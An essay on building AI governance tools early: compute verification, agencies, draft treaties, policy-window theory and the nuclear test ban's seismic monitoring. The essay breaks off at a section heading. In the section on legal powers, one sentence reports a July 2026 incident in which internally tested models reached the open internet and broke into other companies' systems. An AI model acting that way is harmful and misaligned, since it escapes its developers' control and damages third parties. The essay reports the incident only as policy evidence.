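# Building AI governance infrastructure before the political moment that needs it

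## The case for building AI governance tools before they are wanted

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and agreements through which governments and companies steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of its rules can't work without instruments that measure what the rules limit, staff trained to read those instruments, an agency with the legal power to act on the readings and, for rules between countries, a text that those countries can sign. Together, these make up governance infrastructure. Some of it may take years to build, but by many accounts, political chances to adopt strict rules come suddenly and pass quickly. Political scientists call such a chance a policy window, a short period in which a government can adopt a policy that was politically impossible before.

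If both accounts are right, anyone who starts building when the window opens will finish too late. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, therefore recommends preparing treaty frameworks and crisis roles for public safety institutes in advance. It says rapid progress on global AI rules may be feasible only in a crisis, though it does not call a crisis desirable. Whether governments and private funders should pay for this preparation before anyone in power asks for it depends on several claims, some much easier to support than others.

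### Frontier models, training and inference

The systems at issue are frontier AI models, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as particularly capable general-purpose AI. A general-purpose model can write text or code, generate images or operate a computer, whereas a narrow one might only play chess. Nearly all general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight.

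In training, a developer feeds the network a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model for particular uses. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". Running a finished model is called inference, and a chatbot does this every time it answers a question.

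Compute means the specialised chips on which developers train and run models, and the data centres that house those chips. It is one of three main inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider compute the easiest of the three to govern. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, while people can copy data and algorithms in secret.

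People who build governance tools early can build the wrong ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes that use compute thresholds, under which a developer takes on duties once its training passes a set number of arithmetic operations. None of these regimes attaches a duty to inference. Yet a developer can often make up for a smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each question. In the paper's example, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the developer uses more compute on inference. A tool that measured only training would miss this change.

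### Why rivals may refuse limits they cannot check

Verification is any process by which one party, the verifier, checks whether another, the prover, is keeping to agreed rules. In a treaty between two powers, each side has both roles. A government can do some verification alone, for instance by photographing new data centres from space, but satellite images do not show what the chips inside are computing. To check that, the verifier needs the prover's cooperation.

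Suppose two rival states would each rather both slow their AI work than both race. Each would still gain most by racing while the other slowed, and lose most by slowing while the other raced. Racing is then the better choice for each, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer a joint slowdown. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to American AI companies, each of which would lose too much by slowing alone, and reported the wider fear that China would take the lead if only the United States slowed down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same point about states, which may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same.

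The outlook improves when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can detect cheating. Let R be what each side gains per period while both keep the deal, P what each gains when both race, and T what a cheat gains while the other side still complies, with T larger than R and R larger than P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each side gives to the next period compared with the present one. If the victim discovers the cheating after k periods and both sides race from then on, keeping the deal is the better choice when

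δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the deal holds if cheating is detected within six periods and fails if detection takes seven. If cheating is never detected, the left-hand side falls to zero and the deal cannot hold. Faster detection can therefore make an agreement possible even when the parties' interests and mutual distrust have not changed. The formula also assumes that the victim acts on what it finds, so Harack and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate requirement.

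There are two practical obstacles to verifying compliance. A sufficiently thorough inspection may expose military or commercial secrets, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. It is also far harder to show that no undeclared data centre exists than to show that a declared one follows the rules.

States sometimes sign agreements they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, had to wait decades for a solution to its verification problem. Harack and colleagues expect AI to resemble the chemical case because of its potentially high strategic value. Much of the case for early work on verification depends on this judgement about how governments will see AI.

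### Four kinds of governance infrastructure

Measuring instruments are the most technical kind. One AI example is the recomputation check, in which a data centre keeps a record of its work, the verifier picks a random sample, and a computer re-runs the sample to see whether the results match what the operator declared. To keep each side from learning the other's secrets, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes re-running the sample in a data centre that both sides trust, which would also have to be built.

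Governance tools are of little use without staffed agencies. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants CAISI to become the federal government's central hub for AI expertise and to post staff inside the leading AI companies. A legislature can approve an agency's budget in a day, but the agency must then recruit people who understand frontier models, often in competition with the companies that make them.

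An agency's legal powers determine what it may demand. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and it protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. But according to IFP, the law would not have required OpenAI to disclose a July 2026 incident in which models being tested internally reached the open internet and broke into other companies' systems.

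The cheapest governance tools to produce are off-the-shelf agreements, which are treaties or protocols written in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text for such a treaty, which would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans until developers can proceed safely.

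The four kinds depend on one another. A treaty that promises inspections needs instruments that can perform them, and inspectors who have those instruments need a legal right to enter the building. The four kinds also differ in cost, in lead time (the time from the decision to build a tool or institution to the day people can rely on it) and in how quickly they go out of date. Evidence that a draft treaty sped up one negotiation is therefore weak evidence for funding a new chip.

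### The argument in five premises

The case for building early has five premises.

1. Policy windows open unpredictably. Many follow a focusing event, a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Chatham House cautions that not every crisis changes governance. If officials could foresee a window several years ahead, they could wait for the forecast before spending anything. Political-science research on how windows open bears on this premise, as does the timing of past ones.

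2. Windows are short. The relevant length runs from the moment when leaders become willing to act to the moment when their attention moves on or opponents regroup. The histories of nuclear test bans, pandemics and financial crises supply examples, and the AI politics of 2026 supplies a recent one.

3. The tools take longer to build than a window lasts. This can be true of one tool and false of another. Inspectors who count chips need permission more than they need inventions, while a new secure chip has to go through design, testing and manufacture. Prototypes and expert estimates of lead times are the main evidence. Scher and Thiergart sort verification methods along these lines, separating those that governments could introduce quickly, given the political will, from those that need substantial work beforehand.

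4. Tools that exist when the window opens change what governments decide. Chatham House holds that crises tend to put existing mechanisms to work more often than they produce new ones, and gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, draws a similar lesson from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose theory gives an advantage to proposals that are ready in time. The best test is to compare historical crises in which a tool was ready with crises in which it was missing.

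5. Building early costs little compared with what is at stake. Budgets and cost models bear on this premise. So do cases of preparation that failed or did harm, because money is only part of the cost: officials can misuse a surveillance power, and a poor tool can create false confidence.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether having tools ready changes decisions. *Best practices already exist*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that the bottleneck is political will. It points to safety measures that companies already know about and have not adopted, and on that view another tool would also go unused. The essay nonetheless accepts that a crisis leads to action only where someone has prepared beforehand. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that the conditions for preventive international agreements will ever exist.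 If that is right, verification tools for such agreements would never be used, though tools for domestic law still might be.

The premises combine into a rough formula for the net value of building a tool early, p × q × V − C. Here p is the chance that a window opens while the tool is ready and still useful, q is the chance that having the tool by then, rather than too late, changes the decision, V is the value of the changed decision, and C is the full cost. If V is the prevention of a global catastrophe, even small values of p and q can justify a high cost. This makes the argument appealing, but it is also the argument's main weakness, because a large enough V would justify almost any tool. Choosing between tools requires estimating q and C for each one, as well as the chance that it would do harm.

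### Building, using and regulating

Building a tool is a different decision from using it. A government can pay for a device that detects large training runs without ever limiting them. Employees of AI companies relied on this distinction when they wrote to the US government in July 2026. They requested tools for pacing (deliberately limiting or steering the speed of frontier AI development) but did not ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

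Building a tool can't be fully separated from the policy it serves, because a finished tool makes that policy cheaper and more credible, and so more likely. That is the reason to build it early, but it also gives people who oppose any slowdown a reason to oppose the tools. IFP offers those who fear a broad ban a reason to support them. Without good verification, governments that want to limit the riskiest work may have to resort to large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, whereas better tools would let them restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone.

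Building governance tools early is also different from regulating early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts before it understands the risks may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government can avoid part of this dilemma by preparing to regulate without yet regulating. This is the idea behind what Winter and Bullock call "radical optionality" in their paper of that name. It avoids only part of the dilemma because some preparation is itself regulation. For example, a duty to report incidents gives officials information for later decisions, but companies bear the cost of complying from the day it takes effect.

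### What each kind of evidence can show

Political-science theory can explain why a government ignores a proposal for ten years and then adopts it within weeks, but it cannot predict when an opportunity to adopt AI governance will arise or which tool would matter then.

Historical cases show how governments made decisions with the tools they had, but nobody can rerun a negotiation without those tools. Claims about what a tool contributed therefore rest on documents, timing and comparison. Historians write about the tools that made a treaty possible and seldom about those that sat in storage, so the comparison has to include preparation that failed or went unused. The cases also don't carry over directly to AI. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from its seismic waves, but a training run produces no such signal.

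A hardware prototype is good evidence that a method can work, but much weaker evidence that the method would withstand a major power's determined attempts to cheat or that anyone could install it across thousands of data centres.

For tools that do not yet exist, expert estimates may be the only guide to lead times. Few people are in a position to make them. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that figure optimistic. Aaron Scher co-wrote both Scher and Thiergart's study and the one by Harack and colleagues, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation. People who work on verification may also have a stake in its prospects, though they are often the only ones who know the engineering.

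Building a cost model requires writing down assumptions, and the model can show which assumption a conclusion depends on. But the result usually depends most on the probabilities of a policy window and of a catastrophe, which the model cannot provide. The events of 2026 are the only direct evidence on the politics of slowing frontier AI, but they cover a single year, and many of the decisions they prompted are still pending.

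## What political science says about policy windows

The idea of a policy window comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of why the US federal government takes up some ideas and ignores others. Kingdon drew on about 240 interviews with people involved in federal policy, mostly in health and transport. His theory, which scholars now usually call the multiple streams framework, is the main academic support for the advice to have proposals ready before anyone in power wants them.

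### Solutions in search of problems

Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972 to describe decisions in universities and other complex organisations. In this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choosing arise independently, and the outcome depends on which of them coincide. A decision need not begin with a problem for which someone then finds a solution, as people usually imagine. In a passage reproduced on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page, Kingdon quotes the three men's phrase "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". For example, an official might promote a plan in order to expand a department and find a problem for it later.

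*Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) sets out the assumptions behind this picture. Policy-makers often don't know at first which policy they prefer, they have very little time for each issue, and they come and go while a decision is under way. They also face ambiguity, meaning that people can reasonably see the same situation in several ways. More data can reduce uncertainty but can't settle whether COVID-19 was mainly a matter of public health, civil rights or the economy. An advocate who offers both a plan and a way of seeing the problem can therefore influence which policy they come to prefer.

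### The three streams

In the problem stream, a condition people had tolerated becomes a problem they expect the government to deal with. This can happen because an indicator such as unemployment gets worse, a focusing event draws attention, or an existing programme visibly fails.

Proposals develop in the policy stream, among researchers, civil servants, legislative staff and interest-group analysts. Kingdon compared their ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup", which collide, combine and mostly disappear. Specialists propose an idea, revise it in response to criticism and propose it again, often for years, in a process called "softening up". The proposal improves, and the people who will later advise on it get used to it. The proposals most likely to survive are technically feasible, affordable, compatible with the specialists' values and able to win a majority.

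The politics stream consists of the parties and officials in power, pressure from interest groups, and the "national mood", meaning public opinion as politicians perceive it.

A policy entrepreneur invests time and reputation in a proposal and tries to join the three streams, which Kingdon called coupling. Coupling is most likely to work while a policy window is open. Windows can open in the problem stream, as after a disaster, or in the politics stream, as after an election. According to Herweg and colleagues, they do not open in the policy stream. On this view, finishing an AI verification tool would not by itself make leaders willing to use it. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, give existing solutions a slightly larger role, since attention can also shift to a problem when people sense that someone has already worked out a good solution.

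The US tax reform of 1986 shows how the streams can meet. Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* traces the proposal to tax experts in the Treasury Department, who wanted to remove many special tax breaks because they considered them unfair. In 1981, the government created generous new loopholes and lost a great deal of revenue, which made the problem more pressing. By the mid-1980s, politicians in both parties supported closing loopholes and using the proceeds to cut tax rates for everyone. The experts' plan now also appealed to people who cared more about simplicity or economic efficiency than about fairness.

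### Why windows close

Windows close when participants feel they have dealt with the issue, when they fail to get any action, or when the events that caused the alarm pass, according to SuperSummary's guide to Kingdon's book. The Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, adds that windows can also close when key personnel change or when no single alternative emerges. That last cause supports early preparation most directly, because a government with five competing half-finished plans may lose its chance just as one with no plan would.

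Many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Because attention shifts quickly and solutions take time to develop, Cairney (2018) advises advocates in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* to develop a solution first, then look for a problem it could address. However, a long period of building acceptance for a proposal is typical of the US federal government, where many actors can block it, while smaller governments and other countries have more opportunity to import a ready-made solution and adapt it. If AI rules spread this way, one country's preparation could help several others.

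### Four views of preparation

The economist Milton Friedman described a similar process in the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, writing that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 essay on the online forum LessWrong, turns this into a strategy of predicting possible crises, publishing proposals for them and keeping those proposals ready in a binder. One of its examples is the PATRIOT Act, which the US adopted the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, long before investigators had finished.

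One reader of the essay pointed out that the Trump administration has, without any obvious crisis, made many changes that had seemed politically impossible. Kingdon's framework allows for this, since a change of government is enough to open a window, but Friedman's "only a crisis" does not. Another reader warned policy-makers to expect many prepared plans, from groups that differ widely in honesty and foresight. Preparation may then be necessary just to compete, and even the best-prepared proposal may be worse than its competitors.

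Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, examined the crises themselves. As Mucciaroni summarises his work, a focusing event has more influence when it is rare, affects many people, causes visible damage and happens in a large media market. It also matters more in fields with well-organised groups, experts who support change and relatively little polarisation. In course notes on Birkland's research, Mowl explains why such events favour groups that want change. Attention to an issue tends to produce criticism of current policy, a sudden event leaves the people in charge little time to present it favourably, and advocacy groups find it easier to mobilise supporters.

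Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones give long preparation a smaller role. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes sharply in a short burst, because governments can attend to only a few issues at a time. A small community of specialists usually manages each issue. When attention surges, the issue can move to another venue, such as a legislature or a head of government's office, where people are less committed to existing policy. Cairney and Jones explain that radical change may be acceptable there without years of softening up, although Baumgartner and Jones claim this only for some cases.

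These theories point to different kinds of preparation. Kingdon's suggests working for years to persuade specialists, while Friedman's remark suggests keeping an unpopular idea available even if persuasion fails. Birkland's findings support building an organised community that can respond to an event. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, acceptance among AI policy specialists might matter little once presidents take over the issue. But these differences all concern how people come to accept a policy. A president who overrules a sceptical adviser still needs someone to have built any measuring instrument the policy requires.

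### What the studies found

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined how disasters influence debate. According to Farr's summary of the article for a university course, Birkland coded testimony to the US Congress on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents by each speaker's affiliation and attitude to policy. Most focusing events changed the dominant issues in their field.

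The comparison between earthquakes and hurricanes is the most informative about preparation. Birkland's model explained attention to earthquakes better, which lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare attribute to there being more politics around earthquakes. When witnesses on earthquakes weren't discussing a particular disaster, they talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. This fits the view that an organised community sustains a policy between disasters, but the two fields differ in many other ways.

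An event can change the agenda without changing the law. The best-known case in which an event did lead to a law is the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Birkland's *After Disaster* credits the spill with ending a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation. Congress had been considering proposals throughout that period, so the case shows how an event can help an old proposal become law, but not what Congress would have done if it had had no proposals to work from.

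Kingdon's framework is popular, but few studies test it as a whole. Michael Jones and co-authors reviewed the literature in *A River Runs Through It* (2016). Of the 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited the framework, only 311 applied it, according to Cairney and Jones's report of the review. Of those 311, 88% were qualitative and 39 stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones also examined 41 studies in depth and found three that tested hypotheses. Nearly all 41 came from a list that one of the framework's leading scholars had chosen to show its promise.

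The few direct tests produced mixed results. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed Texas school superintendents about policies to prevent violence. They found that people who helped define the problems were much more likely to help design the solutions, whereas separate streams would involve different people in each. Mucciaroni notes that local school politics may differ from federal politics. Michael McLendon found more support for the framework in a study of three US states that considered decentralising higher education. Drawing on 61 interviews, among other evidence, McLendon found that events fitted the framework far better than they fitted theories of gradual or fully rational decision-making. The proposal to decentralise also predated the problem that politicians later attached it to.

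In a 1998 quantitative study of Canada, Michael Howlett found that policy windows following regular events such as elections were far more common than random ones. Someone planning an AI agency could therefore aim for the start of a new government's term instead of waiting for a disaster. The finding is less helpful for measures that only a severe shock would make acceptable, which may include strict limits on frontier AI.

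### AI policy in the United States

The closest application to AI is Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), which analysed 63 US policy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as important. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled over 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and people they discussed. The study compared a "traditional" approach, concerned with growth and national competitiveness, with a "transformative" one, concerned with social and ethical goals.

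Scandals and accidents had little visible influence. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, such as a technical advance or a military development, while only ten mentioned a transformative one, such as a scandal or protest. Nearly 96% of the events mentioned were traditional. Wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes had been widely publicized, but very few appeared in the documents. Warnings from prominent people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were also almost absent. An alarming event may therefore get press coverage without appearing in the documents that officials use to plan policy.

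Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but ethics was the main theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Ethical concerns often appeared in mission statements but got less attention in the specific measures. Schiff suggests that officials found some proposals contrary to their values and others not technically ready. In 2019, for example, the Department of Commerce and its standards institute reported broad agreement that AI standards should cover ethical issues, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". Issues for which people imagined a technical fix, such as privacy, fared better than calls to reduce inequality.

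This is some evidence that AI proposals need a workable method behind them. It is weaker evidence that a method would have changed the outcome, because Schiff presents the explanations as preliminary and did not compare otherwise similar proposals with and without a method. A single researcher did all the coding. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, and the sample left out lobbying and congressional hearings. The documents also predate the public release of powerful chatbots in late 2022.

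### Windows in autocracies

Kingdon studied a democracy with a free press, but a broad agreement on frontier AI would probably have to include China. Herweg and colleagues ask how Kingdon's framework would have to change for autocracies. A government that controls the media may be able to hide a focusing event, and officials have little reason to report one that their own mistakes caused. Herweg and colleagues therefore expect autocracies to ignore many problems for longer, but to respond fast when the leader sees a threat to the regime's stability.

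Specialists in a democracy can keep working on an idea that the current government dislikes, because the next government may want it. In an autocracy a change of government is much less likely, so an idea has little future unless the leader is expected to approve it. Herweg and colleagues suggest that this expected approval can outweigh doubts about cost and technical feasibility. An earlier study of China by Xufeng Zhu went further, arguing that technically infeasible proposals could do better than feasible ones if they were politically acceptable. Herweg and colleagues doubt that this holds for autocracies in general.

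New leaders can open large windows, as Deng Xiaoping did for economic reform in the late 1970s. Smaller ones may follow the appointment of a minister or a new member of the leader's inner circle. For AI governance, this suggests that a prototype might matter less in Beijing than support from officials and scientists close to the leadership. But the article derives its hypotheses from theory and existing case studies and doesn't test them. An international agreement would also be unusual because China's partners would judge for themselves whether a verification tool worked.

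### Can window theory be wrong?

Mucciaroni argues that the framework as a whole can't be refuted. If an issue reaches the agenda, by definition somebody important considered it a problem and the politics allowed it. Windows have the same problem. After a law passes, a historian can always find the moment when it became possible. If nothing passes, one scholar can conclude that no window opened and another that one closed before anyone used it. Claiming that most windows go unused, or judging whether 2026 was a window for AI, requires a way to identify windows that doesn't depend on the result.

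Looking only at successes can make preparation seem more effective than it is. Suppose 20 major reforms all had a proposal ready when their window opened. If proposals were ready in 40 windows altogether, half of them succeeded, but if they were ready in 2,000, only 1% did. Measuring the effect of preparation also requires the success rate for windows in which no proposal was ready. None of the studies above measures that effect. Chatham House's comparison of crises addresses the question with historical cases.

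Defenders of the framework have some answers. Researchers can identify certain windows before knowing what follows, because the date of a change of government is public. Herweg and colleagues also tie windows in the problem stream to conditions that seem to threaten a government's re-election, which polls could help to measure in advance. Parts of the theory can fail a test, as the separation of the streams did in Texas. Defenders also argue, less convincingly, that the streams need only flow "as if" they were independent. This makes the idea useful for organising a case study, but it means evidence like Robinson and Eller's cannot count against it.

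Another objection would remain even with better definitions. Mucciaroni considers the framework better at explaining when an agenda changes than how or why, because it concentrates on temporary conditions such as moods, crises and majorities. Ideologies and institutions can keep an issue off the agenda for decades. The streams also influenced one another in the tax reform, since earlier tax policy had made the problem worse and the growing losses made the experts' solution more attractive. Leicht raises a structural objection of this kind, doubting that the conditions for preventive AI agreements will ever exist. Strategic rivalry could block them through one crisis after another, however good the available drafts were.

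### From proposals to machines

Kingdon's theory requires a ready proposal that specialists have worked out and come to accept. A draft AI treaty is such a proposal, but applying the theory to a device that monitors chips or to a trained inspectorate requires a further argument, because these are not proposals.

Technical feasibility provides part of the case for building infrastructure early. A working prototype can convince officials that a proposal is practical, which should help it survive in the policy stream. But a successful demonstration may be enough to convince them, and it would cost far less than equipping thousands of data centres.

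Several studies that Cairney and Jones discuss suggest that officials may also adopt a vague solution and look for a detailed one later, sometimes at another level of government. Leaders could likewise use a window to create an AI agency by law, then spend years recruiting staff and developing instruments. In that case, preparing in advance would save time but would not determine whether the policy passed.

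This approach works less well between distrustful rivals, who may not accept limits in exchange for a verification system that engineers hope to finish in five years. Interviews about American health and transport policy can't establish whether states bargaining with each other refuse to agree until such a system works.

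## Seismic monitoring and the nuclear test bans

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but kept testing underground, partly because they couldn't agree on how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Seismologists largely solved that problem within a few years, but a treaty against all tests came only in 1996 and has still not entered into force. Seismic monitoring was therefore not ready when the political opportunity came, and once it was ready, governments went decades without using it for a full ban.

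Public demand for a test ban grew out of fears about fallout. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Underground testing offered a way to avoid fallout, and on 19 September 1957 the US set off Rainier, the first nuclear explosion whose radioactive products all stayed below ground. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT. Governments could detect explosions in the air from sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, but they could detect a well-contained underground test only from seismic waves, vibrations that earthquakes also produce.

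### A network designed from one explosion

President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts in April 1958. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first refused because he considered a test ban a political question, not a scientific one. When he agreed to the meeting, the two sides still disagreed about its purpose. Soviet officials expected it to settle the details of a treaty that was bound to follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

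The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. A single Western team from the US, Britain, France and Canada faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union and three of its allies, as Scoville recounts in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. The experts' only data on underground nuclear explosions came from the Rainier test.

A monitoring network has to detect and locate an event, then identify it as an explosion or an earthquake. In 1958, the experts accepted only one method of identification, which used P-waves, the first waves to reach a distant station. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward first movement at any station would therefore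 rule out an explosion.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations, which the Soviet side called unacceptable. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with an array of about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100. Each inspection team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 1958).

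The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan. The next day, Eisenhower offered to negotiate on the basis of the experts' report, and stressed that Soviet experts had agreed with its conclusions. The system was still only a design on paper, but that was enough to start formal talks, which opened on 31 October. All three powers stopped testing soon afterwards.

### How new data raised the standard of proof

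In October 1958, shortly before the talks opened, the US carried out a series of tests called Hardtack II. In January 1959, American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the new data made Penney's network look much weaker, with 90% identification at about 20 kilotons rather than five. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, assured US officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's.

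Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s the true figure for those two countries was about zero.

Part of the error lay in the conversion from magnitude to yield. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of seismic waves, so one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude. For an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons, Romney apparently used the formula

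m = 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y.

Later studies found m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y for typical explosions at the Nevada test site and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. A magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons by Romney's formula, but about 10 in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. The rock around an explosion affects how much of its energy becomes seismic waves, and the rock the waves pass through affects how much of the signal survives. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, Romney's underestimate of the magnitude of a five-kiloton Soviet test led him to greatly overestimate the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for it.

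In early 1959, the physicist Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation raised a different problem. If a country set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and much less energy would escape as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so an explosion that would normally register as magnitude 6 might register as about 3.5.

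Until then, the experts had asked how well a network could identify ordinary tests. Latter's argument meant that a network also had to catch a government working hard to hide one. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. They later accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. Small explosions in cavities supported Latter's basic idea, though they reduced the seismic signal by a factor of less than 300. Digging the cavities was also difficult. In 1962, American researchers planned one for an explosion of just 0.1 kilotons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965, they had spent more than that and had not begun to build the cavity.

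### Vela Uniform and the seismograph network

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner how to improve the Geneva system without adding staffed posts. The panel met on 6 and 7 January 1959. In its first findings, which the State Department has published as *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the panel recommended larger arrays of seismometers and automatic stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. It also wanted new instruments in the world's existing seismic stations within a year, even if the US had to supply them alone.

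The panel's full report followed in March. It proposed about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and another $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions. Until then, basic seismology in the US had received about $0.7 million a year in national support.

The Department of Defense responded on 2 September 1959 with a research programme called Vela, run by its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). According to Defense Media Network, Vela Uniform covered seismology, Vela Hotel developed satellites, and Vela Sierra developed ground-based detectors. The National Academies' *Research Support History* puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or roughly $20 million a year, including the cost of building and running large instrument arrays.

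The US Coast and Geodetic Survey used Vela money to build the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which soon grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the US. Each station recorded continuously in the same format, so for the first time seismologists could easily compare records from all over the world. Six of the stations picked up the first Soviet underground nuclear test in October 1961, less than three years after the Berkner panel first met.

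Vela began almost four years before the 1963 treaty, but DARPA's own history gives a misleading impression of this sequence. DARPA's *Vela* describes the programme's sensors as supporting the treaty and places the seismograph network "later in the 1960s and 1970s". Bates (1961) explained in *Vela Uniform* that Eisenhower had announced a major expansion of the seismic programme in May 1960 to support ongoing negotiations on a ban that would cover underground tests, which the 1963 treaty allowed. DARPA's description better suits the Vela satellites, which watched for explosions that the treaty prohibited.

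Eisenhower already wanted a test ban when the Vela programme started, ten months after formal talks had opened, so Vela is not an example of a tool built before anyone in power wanted it. It is useful as a precedent for AI mostly because it shows what was lost by starting late.

### Twenty inspections or three

The talks increasingly focused on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events in the Soviet Union. The US wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections, while the Soviet government feared espionage and wanted a political limit on their number. Richards and Zavales trace the offers each side made.

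| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February to March 1960 | About 20 a year | No quota offered |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The suspension of tests collapsed during the negotiations. In September 1961, the Soviet Union began its most extensive test series so far, for which it had clearly been preparing. The American laboratories were not ready. Their managers had not even let them buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to resume testing. An American panel later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the suspension.

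Meanwhile, Vela was changing the American position. Earlier estimates, based on earthquake records from 1932 and 1936, had put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 at 100 a year. Better data lowered the estimate to about 40. Results like these gave the US enough confidence to propose a new comprehensive treaty with fewer inspections on 27 August 1962. The estimates and the offers changed within the same three years, which is good evidence that research can influence a negotiation.

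The number of inspections the US requested depended on politics as well as technical findings. In 1960, the US had proposed inspecting about 30% of unidentified events. By 1962, it expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of magnitude 4.75 or more in the Soviet Union each year. Inspecting 30% of those would have meant three to five inspections, close to the Soviet offer of three. American negotiators still asked for eight to ten. They had dropped the 4.75 threshold by then, so the ban would also have covered smaller explosions, which are harder to identify. They also needed a number that the Senate would accept.

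### The treaty of 1963

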